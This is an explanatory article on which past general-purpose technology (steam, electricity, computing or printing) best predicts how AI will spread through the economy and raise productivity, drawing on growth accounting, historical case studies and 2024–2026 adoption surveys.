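# Steam, electricity, computing or printing: which past technology best predicts how AI will spread through the economy?

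## What is a general-purpose technology, and is AI one?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. Since generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) became popular in late 2022, economists and forecasters have studied these older technologies to predict how AI will spread and what it will do to output. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. People who expect AI to take decades cite findings like this. Others answer that AI can spread much faster because it reaches users through devices they already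 own. Some think no precedent applies, because AI could replace labour itself instead of giving workers a better tool.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three predictions. A precedent might predict the speed of adoption (how quickly the share of people or firms using the technology at all rises), the delay before productivity rises, or the size of the productivity gain. It can predict one of these well and another poorly. After the First World War, British factories switched to electric power faster than American ones, but American manufacturing had a much larger productivity gain (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Adoption figures also leave out intensity of use, which is how much of their work adopters do with the technology. Diffusion, the whole process by which a technology spreads, includes both adoption and intensity of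 use.

### Measuring the gain

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Take a bakery whose staff work the same hours as last year but bake 15 percent more bread: its labour productivity has risen by 15 percent. The owner has also been buying equipment, and the bakery's capital (ovens, mixers, vans) has grown by 30 percent. How much of the extra bread comes from the equipment? Growth accounting is the method economists use to answer this. They weight the growth of capital by the share of income that goes to capital, here one third:

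growth in output per hour = capital's share × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

15 = ⅓ × 30 + 5

The equipment accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. The other 5 are growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Nobody observes this growth directly; it is what remains after subtracting the equipment's contribution. It may reflect a real improvement, such as a kitchen layout that shortens the distance bakers carry dough, or a measurement error, such as an oven left out of the accounts.

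The same method can measure the contribution of a single technology. If ovens alone earn a fifth of the bakery's income, and the stock of ovens grew by 40 percent, then ovens explain 8 of the 10 points that came from equipment. The split between equipment and the remainder matters for AI because a firm can buy software and change nothing else, or it can reorganise its work around the software. The benefit of reorganising tends to appear in the remainder, as the big gains from factory electrification did.

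### The criteria, and the trouble with long lists

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave economists the standard criteria in 1995: the technology spreads to most sectors, it keeps getting better, and it makes invention easier in the sectors that adopt it. Their example for the last of these was the electric motor. It cut energy costs, but it also let engineers design more efficient factories, and those designs were inventions in their own right. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw offered a slightly longer version in 1998. They asked for wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, application in many different products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies, existing or still to come. (Two technologies are complementary when each makes the other more valuable.)

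Lipsey and his co-authors counted the waterwheel, steam, electricity, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet as general-purpose technologies, along with ways of organising work such as the factory system and mass production. David and Wright worried that, with lists this long, "the concept may be getting out of hand". They suggested that history may be too short to hold so many separate revolutions, and preferred to fold the smaller entries into the larger ones, treating Henry Ford's assembly line, for instance, as part of electrification. The lists have not shrunk since. One from 2005 runs from the domestication of plants to the internet and includes the three-masted sailing ship.

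*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, answers critics by expanding the criteria to six. One addition, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, excludes the felt-tip pen, which the historian Alexander Field had offered as a general-purpose innovation of no great consequence. The printing press still qualifies because its single purpose served the whole economy. The review accepts that some cases remain borderline, just as economists accept the word "oligopoly" without agreeing on the exact number of firms.

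In this defence, Bekar and his co-authors define general-purpose technologies by what they do and leave their effect on growth out of the definition. The first theoretical models of these technologies had a slowdown followed by a surge built into them, but more recent models imply neither. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't show that its productivity gains will come late or be large. David and Wright were also wary of timetables, although David himself had drawn the famous comparison between the computer and the dynamo. They thought the comparison could show that the 1990s were too early for disappointment with computers, but not when or whether a surge would come, since that depended on choices that firms and governments had yet to make.

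### Breadth: what AI could do and where people use it

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how widely AI could apply. "GPT" is both the name of OpenAI's family of models and economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology. Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI. The study used O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and, separately, OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored tasks on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. The possible scores were no, yes with the model alone, or yes but only with more software built on top of the model.

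The result is a measure of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Counting tasks that need extra software at half weight, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in those with at least half exposed. The model alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks. With the extra software, that share rose to 47 percent on the human scores and 56 percent on GPT-4's.

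Eloundou and colleagues made this early estimate of potential with 2023 models in mind and attached no dates to it. They acknowledged its weaknesses. Their annotators knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations. The humans and GPT-4 agreed only about two thirds of the time on the half-weight measure, and the estimate rated barbers as fairly exposed.

Three years later, the exposure scores can be checked against survey data. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. The exposure score for the model alone explained only about 5 percent of the differences in use between occupations. The score that counts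 added software in full explained about 50 percent of those differences and 44 percent of the differences between tasks. That fits the view that AI spreads along with the tools people build around it, though another possible explanation is that newer models do unaided what GPT-4 needed help with.

Half the variation is still unexplained, which is a lot. The table compares the rate of use that the software-inclusive score would predict with the rate Bick and colleagues found, for some of the occupations where the two differ most.

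| Occupation | Predicted share using generative AI at work (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54 | 8 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61 | 17 |
| Customer service representatives | 61 | 30 |
| Special education teachers | 39 | 71 |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36 | 76 |
| Construction equipment operators | 20 | 61 |

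Some of this is probably noise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and the figure for construction equipment operators looks odd. But there is a pattern. The clerical jobs that fall short involve confidential records, compliance rules and fixed procedures, while workers in the jobs that overshoot tend to decide how to do their work themselves. Bick and colleagues suggest both as explanations but could not test either directly.

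They call current use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI on the job. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a usage rate above 50 percent, and none has a rate above 70 percent. The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. Experience with AI seems to account for some of the difference between workers. Among people who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier apply it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs, although keen people may simply have started sooner.

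AI therefore meets the breadth criterion, based on evidence of both its actual use and its potential. For predicting the speed of adoption, the exposure scores roughly indicate which occupations will adopt AI but poorly predict which workers will.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

A technology can reach every workplace and still do little for long-run growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. Nearly all work needs light, so cheap bulbs raised output per hour wherever firms installed them. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate.

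The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, kept improving, and firms kept finding new uses for it. It therefore produced a series of overlapping gains, each like the light bulb's, over a longer period. The compound microscope is an example of a method of invention, a tool that makes research more productive. Such a tool lowers the cost of discoveries in general, so it can raise the growth rate for as long as the cheaper research keeps producing them.

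Invented numbers can illustrate how these paths diverge. Suppose AI is a light bulb that raises output per hour by 10 percent over twenty years. That adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. If AI is a dynamo, a second wave of similar size arrives as the first runs out, and growth stays half a point higher for as long as such waves continue. If AI is a microscope that raises growth by half a point permanently, output per hour is about 10 percent higher after twenty years and 35 percent higher after sixty. The three paths are identical for the first twenty years, so nobody could use early productivity figures, however good, to work out which path the economy was on. Baily and his co-authors therefore look at the characteristics of the technology instead.

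The case for the dynamo begins with continuing improvement, for which the evidence is strong. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the journal version of the study, published in spring 2026, tests whether the same money buys more over time. This is a stricter test than rising benchmark scores, which a developer can achieve by buying more computing power. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model roughly every eight months through 2024. Hardware also got cheaper. A $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that AI runs on, delivered 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, while a $299 one delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, a nearly sixtyfold fall in the price of computation.

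It is harder to judge whether AI leads to further invention. Baily and colleagues point to ChatGPT, a simple chat window that opened existing models to the public, and to coding agents that edit and test programs on their own, software that connects AI to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) provides some measured evidence from programming. It reports that generative AI leads programmers to try more unfamiliar libraries (packages of ready-made code) and to combine libraries in ways nobody had before. However, most of these examples are close to the software industry. The inventions that made electricity profitable were new ways of running a factory, and Baily and colleagues consider it an open question whether firms will reorganise around AI on that scale. They note that earlier kinds of AI caught on mainly in firms that had been digital from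 the start and had little to reorganise. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on data from ChatGPT, describes firms as still learning where the technology belongs in their work, and cautions against treating rapid adoption as evidence that productivity has been transformed.

The microscope comparison matters most for the size of the gain. Crafts argues that the essence of the first industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which added little to productivity growth at first and a great deal later, and that AI might repeat this. Baily and colleagues list ways in which generative AI already helps researchers: it repairs flawed images and fills gaps in data, finds patterns in large bodies of text, drafts papers and grant applications, and replaces some physical experiments with simulations. Their indicators measure AI's effect on research less directly. US patents related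 to AI have run about 50 percent above their earlier level since 2019, but a patent on AI shows that people are researching AI, not that AI is speeding up research. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors, but such statements are easy to make. Neither series counts discoveries.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is probably both a dynamo and a microscope, though they call the evidence "suggestive". *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, an OECD paper by Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), also finds that it appears to meet all three standard criteria, though the productivity gains may not be immediate. That conclusion looks safe for breadth and improvement, but for further invention it is reasonable for software and premature for most other industries.

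Even if generative AI is a general-purpose technology like the dynamo, it might not speed up productivity growth. Baily and colleagues observe that machine learning and earlier information technology already contribute to the recent productivity trend, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth above the trend.

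## What happened with steam, electricity, computing and printing?

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity for the next sixty years. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to labour productivity each year. It counted the stationary engines that drove pumps and mills, as well as the railways, which at first depended entirely on steam.

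| Period | Stationary engines (percentage points a year) | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about 80 years after the patent, when railways supplied more than two thirds of it. Factory steam engines never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year.

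Steam contributed little to growth largely because engines were a small part of the economy. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew quickly, by 5.2 percent a year, but income from engines was only 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year. The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06 points. In 1830, when steam matched water as a source of power in Britain, engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock.

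There were so few engines because they weren't worth the money for most users. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. It needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that took the older Newcomen engine 30 pounds, but the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only 5. A textile mill in a district with cheap coal paid about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870. High pressure required stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted it early in the century, but it made economic sense for textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Until then, a waterwheel was often cheaper. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used practically none.

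Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, meaning gains that reach other firms or come from reorganising work around the technology. He argues these were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. After 1850, better engines probably helped factories to expand and cluster. Counting that benefit would raise the estimate of steam's total contribution and place more of it late in the century.

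### Electricity

The best-known account of a delayed payoff is about factory motors. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the computers of his time with electric power around 1900, which was two decades old and had not yet raised output much. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine had already traced the several arrangements factories went through as they switched to electric power.

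In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the steps in the work.

From the 1880s some factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s factories began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A department could run or stop independently, and managers could put related machines together. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product.

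The big gain came from putting a motor on each machine (unit drive). Without overhead shafts, factories could have lighter roofs and a single storey, cranes could move materials anywhere in the building, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts at technical meetings may have been biased, but they agreed on where the benefit came from. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

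The best factory layout for electric motors was known by about 1900, but most factories took another two decades or more to adopt it. Electric motors provided under 5 percent of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. According to David and Wright, the share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. They attribute the delay mainly to old factories that were still serviceable and not worth scrapping for a better layout. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until large regional power stations brought its price down after about 1914. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new plants around the new layout.

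Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already surged in the previous decade. Factories also began to need less capital per unit of output, as one would expect if they were getting rid of shafts and heavy buildings.

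*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates how much of this acceleration was due to electricity. It uses a comparison by David and Wright, in which productivity growth accelerated most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely. The comparison implies that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing's total factor productivity growth, or about half of the acceleration. Manufacturing was roughly 30 percent of the economy, so the national effect was about 0.7 points. Adding investment in power stations and electrical equipment brings electricity's contribution to 0.98 points a year in the 1920s. Without the benefits of unit drive, it would have been about 0.3 points.

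Researchers long lacked evidence from individual factories because the manuscript records of the US manufacturing census had been destroyed. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used state reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, which supports David's account that the gains occurred within individual factories.

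David and Wright, however, think technology alone does not explain the surge, and they stress a second cause, scarce labour. More than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 kept the numbers down. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited electrified plants, where a careless operator could disrupt continuous production and an experienced one could make better use of a separately powered machine. If they are right, the surge needed a shock to the labour market that had little to do with electricity.

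This is one reason David and Wright were cautious about using the dynamo to predict the computer. By the late 1980s, computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through American factories by 1900, and the growth rates for the two kinds of equipment were nearly identical. David and Wright reported this similarity but warned that it could easily be coincidence.

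### Computing

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The joke was a little unfair, judging by the US growth accounts that Crafts uses, which were compiled by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Computing and communications equipment, including software, contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Steam's contribution never reached even the lowest of these figures. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists had expected so much more from computing.

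Still, the productivity slowdown behind Solow's remark was real. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, put American total factor productivity growth at 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989, compared with about 1.4 percent in the decades before. Computing can contribute a lot to growth even when total growth is low, because the rest of the economy may be slowing down. Growth accounts also don't show how much slower growth would have been without computers. A firm that buys computers may buy fewer machines of other kinds, and growth accounts include what the computers added without subtracting what those other machines would have added.

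Some of computing's lead over the older technologies also comes from better statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine with twice the power at the same price counts as a price cut. Nobody has comparable prices for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's contribution in 1974–95 is still far above steam's, but roughly level with electricity's average of 0.56 points in 1899–1929.

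The source of the gain is perhaps more relevant to AI. Of the 1.79 points in 1996–2001, 1.02 came from firms acquiring more computing equipment and software, and 0.77 from rising productivity in the industries that made it. None of the gain in these accounts comes from reorganised work, the source of most of electricity's contribution in the 1920s. In 2001 Crafts saw a hint that such gains had begun, because total factor productivity growth outside the computing industries had more than doubled in the late 1990s. That hint is absent from the revised accounts in his 2003 study, which show that this growth was lower in 1996–2001 than in the early 1990s.

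David and Wright's history of the office suggests why reorganisation was slow. In the 1980s cheap personal computers replaced single-purpose machines such as word processors. People produced more documents, and smarter-looking ones, but organisations barely changed how they divided up work. Many firms used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, much as factory owners had once attached electric motors to the old shafts. David and Wright expected networks, handheld devices and the internet to force a more thorough redesign.

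The productivity boom that followed lasted roughly a decade, while steam contributed at least 0.2 percentage points a year for eighty years. US productivity growth slowed again from about 2004, several years too early for the financial crisis to have caused it. The economist Robert Gordon's forecast of slow growth rests partly on how quickly computing's boost faded.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

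Crafts puts the delay before the main productivity gain at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's patent, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. For computing, David counted from the memory chip and microprocessor of 1969–70 in his 1990 comparison. The productivity surge began around 1996, about 25 years later. These shortening delays look like a trend, and extending it to AI would suggest that the main productivity gain will come within a decade or so.

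The trend depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology. Electricity's is when companies first sold power. The equivalent date for computing is about 1951, when companies first sold computers, which makes its delay 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's 40. Steam was in commercial use from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of mines, which makes its delay about 140 years. Measured from these dates, steam was much slower than the other two, but the delay did not shorten between electricity and computing.

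The end dates are also uncertain, because they depend on how the end of the delay is defined. If the delay ends when a technology first contributes as much as steam did at its peak, computing had done so by 1974–90, within a few years of the microprocessor. If firms must also have reorganised their work and the gains must show up across most industries, as they did in the 1920s, computing may never have reached that point. The comparison also mixes Britain with the United States, and three cases would be very few even if the dates were exact.

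A better argument for shorter delays starts from their causes. The University of Sussex's summary of Crafts's 2021 study, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, lists gradual improvement of the technology, slow falls in the price of equipment and the time firms take to reorganise. Computers improved and got cheaper far faster than steam engines did, so the first two causes weakened, but there is much less evidence that firms have become quicker at reorganising. Part of the measured delay may also be a statistical effect, the productivity J-curve, in which official figures miss the value of reorganisation while firms are still paying for it. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes computing's record as a reason to think that AI's effects could arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies. That seems reasonable if the comparison is with steam, but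 the record gives much less reason to expect AI to be faster than computing.

### Printing

Printing is the oldest of the four precedents and in one way the closest to generative AI, since it made text much cheaper to produce. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450. By 1500, about 200 of more than 1,000 historic European cities had a press, according to Dittmar's *Information technology and economic change*.

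Economists have found no sign of the printing press's effects in national income or productivity, but Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, found them in city growth. Cities that got a press in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities without one. They had not been growing faster beforehand, which is some evidence that printers weren't just choosing cities that were about to do well. The result also held when Dittmar used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from printers' choice of city. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, so the test works if being close to Mainz affected later growth only through printing.

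However, this finding is about city growth, and some of the 60 percent could have come from people moving to printing cities from elsewhere, which wouldn't add to total growth. We can't tell how much by comparing cities.

A large fall in the price of a product also adds little to national income if people spend little on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country spends 0.2 percent of its income on books and printing cuts their price by 90 percent over fifty years. The same books then cost 0.02 percent of income, a total saving of 0.18 percent. That is less than 0.004 percentage points a year, smaller even than steam's contribution before 1800. People will buy more books at the lower price, which adds to the gain, but from a very small base. Cheaper power likewise saved factories little, because power was a small part of their costs, and most of their gains came from the new layout.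 Printing's larger effects would have come from people using books to learn bookkeeping, for example, or to copy a technique from another city. Such gains arrive slowly, and historians have only rough estimates of national income to measure them with.

### Why countries gained differently

Countries with access to the same technology have gained very different amounts from it. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones, because they could adopt a system others had already debugged. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, far below the American rate of over 5 percent in the 1920s. Lost export markets and an overvalued pound held Britain back, but David and Wright also point to its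 workforce. American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them. Generalising from cases like this, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that benefit most from a general-purpose technology are those that train many ordinary engineers to apply it across the economy, which need not be the countries that invent it or dominate its leading industry. His theory implies that the United States should gain more from AI than China, because in his assessment more American universities train competent AI engineers and their ties to industry are closer, even though China has become strong in research. Faster adoption by Chinese firms at first would not refute the theory, which concerns gains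 over decades.

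## Is AI spreading and paying off faster than its predecessors?

### How many people use AI, and how much

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that is unusually easy to compare with data on older technologies. They explain what generative AI is, give examples such as ChatGPT, and ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording mirrors a question about computers that the Census Bureau asked workers every few years from 1984 to 2003 (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*, 2026).

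According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs. But only 5.3 percent of all work hours involved generative AI, and users estimated that it saved them time equal to 2.1 percent of all work hours.

Use at work fell in August. The quarterly series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, rises from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with only one small dip, but the August figure was nearly five points lower. The share of work hours also fell, from the 6.3 percent that Nordqvist (2026) reported for May in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, although the time saved barely changed.

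The cause of the drop is unclear. The survey has averaged more than 4,000 respondents a round, so sampling error alone would seldom produce a drop this large. A summer lull is possible, but there was none in 2025. Some workers may have stopped using AI. Others may no longer think of the AI features in their ordinary software as generative AI, so the survey would miss that use. Use at work was still about three points higher than a year earlier.

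Other surveys differ on the level of AI use at work, and even on whether it is rising or falling. Gallup found that 52 percent of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 and 15 percent used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks three surveys of use at work, and one of them, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, also shows a decline.

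Frequent use, meanwhile, seems to have risen sharply. In polls by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). These figures include personal use, so they don't contradict the drop in use at work. It is hard to tell whether the rise has continued, because the top answer changed to "5 or more days" in the October poll (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

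For firms, the main official source is a Census Bureau survey. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The next month the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17 percent. This jump reflects the broader question rather than a surge in adoption, so the two series aren't directly comparable. By October 2026 the share under the new question was 24 percent.

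Even the broader figure is lower than the figures for workers, mainly because most firms are tiny. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while large firms adopt AI most and employ most people. A November 2025 survey of executives, which weighted firms by number of employees, found that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but this figure appears to describe customers of the payments company Ramp, so it isn't comparable with the Census figure.

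Executives do not expect many more firms to start using AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports a mid-2026 survey of seven countries in which only 4 percent of firms, on net, expected to start using AI over the next three years. If they are right, most further diffusion will have to come from firms that already use AI using it more.

### The starting date decides the comparison

Whether AI is spreading faster than its predecessors depends on the start date chosen for each. Esposito and Zhang count from each technology's first usable product. They date the personal computer to 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale; the commercial internet to 1995; and generative AI to February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. They also mark when a mass-market standard arrived, with the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

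| Technology and survey date | Workers using it (%) | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1984 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Computer, 1993 | 46 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 1997 | 16 | 2 | – |
| Internet, 2001 | 42 | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, mid-2024 | 33 | 5½ | 2 |
| Generative AI, spring 2026 | 45 | 7 | 3½ |
| Generative AI, August 2026 | 41 | 7½ | 4 |

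Generative AI is ahead of the PC by either measure. Its lead is probably larger than the table shows, because the Census question covered any computer, and some offices were using mainframe terminals long before 1977.

The internet spread at a pace closer to generative AI's. Three and a half years after it opened to commercial use, somewhere between 16 and 26 percent of workers used it, so generative AI has spread about twice as fast if we count from the release of ChatGPT. If we count from GPT-2, generative AI is level with the internet on the spring figure and slightly behind on the August one. Internet use at work was 42 percent in both 2001 and 2003, so a pause in AI use at about this level would have a precedent.

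GPT-2 is a questionable starting point for AI because it was a research model with no chat window, and few people outside the field could do much with it. Researchers had been using the internet's predecessors since 1969, so a comparison that starts the internet in 1995 and AI in 2019 starts the internet late and AI early. But starting with ChatGPT leaves out earlier products. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, in 2020. Counting from then, AI took six years to reach 45 percent of workers, while the internet, counted from 1995, reached 42 percent in six years.

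Chatbots are also easier to adopt than PCs were, because employers had to buy PCs and find desks for them, while workers can open a chatbot on a computer they already have. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which compares ChatGPT's uptake with that of earlier consumer technologies, raises a related doubt about whether famous consumer gadgets are the right comparison.

Intensity of use would be a fairer test, but historical data on it are scarce. The nearest equivalent for electricity is the share of factory power supplied by electric motors. Esposito and Zhang put that share at a tenth in 1904, eight years after a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls. Generative AI was involved in about a twentieth of work hours seven and a half years after GPT-2. AI no longer leads on this measure, though the comparison is inexact because the electricity figure covers factory power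 and the AI figure covers working time across the whole economy.

### Why the payoff could lag behind adoption

Fast adoption does not guarantee a fast payoff, as factory owners found when they attached electric motors to their old shafts. The productivity J-curve, proposed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how such a delay would appear in official statistics.

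A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, it has 5 of them redesign its procedures around AI. Sales fall to 95 units a year while the payroll stays at 100 workers, so statisticians record a 5 percent drop in output per worker. But the five are also producing intangible capital, in this case a better way of working. If that capital is counted at what it cost to produce, the firm's total output did not fall.

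In the third year the five return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise output to 110. The statistics now overstate the gain in total factor productivity. Part of the extra 10 units is a return on the firm's investment, but statisticians never recorded that investment, so they attribute all 10 to total factor productivity. If the required return on the investment is 2 units a year, the true gain is 8.

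Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their model to computing. Once they included the hidden investment, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official figure. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware.

People often use the J-curve to explain several years of weak productivity growth, but the imaginary firm's measured productivity falls only in the first year of its two-year redesign, then stays low in the second. Redesigns can keep holding down national productivity growth only if firms move more people into them every year. The example also assumes that the redesign works. If it had failed, the statistics for the first two years would have been the same.

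How a firm uses the technology determines what it must redesign. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions, which improve a single step, from system solutions, which change how the steps fit together. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, including an hour spent writing letters. If AI halves the writing time, the staff save 30 minutes, but the customer still waits about ten days. To shorten the wait, the insurer might let AI assess simple claims as they arrive, which would mean changing who approves payments, how the insurer checks for fraud and what its claims staff do.

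Some evidence suggests that management matters this much. In early 2026, 43 percent of US workers and 32 percent of workers in six European countries used AI for their jobs, according to *Mind the Gap*. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics explain just over half of the gap. Together with whether employers encourage AI use, these differences explain nearly all of it. These correlations suggest that access to the technology is no longer the main obstacle, though firms that encourage AI may differ in other ways.

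The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the delay to last decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each happen at a different speed. New methods can appear every few months. Products take longer because developers must find out where a model fails, and organisations take longer still to change their habits and rules. Testing slows everything down where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

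Narayanan and Kapoor also object that claims about AI outpacing the PC leave out hours of use and the price of a PC. The 2026 data support their point about hours. Their forecast is less convincing for work that is already digital and where mistakes are easy to fix. Brynjolfsson describes "a small cohort of power users" whose AI agents carry out whole sequences of work in hours instead of weeks. If such firms take business from slower rivals, the technology can spread without the rivals reorganising.

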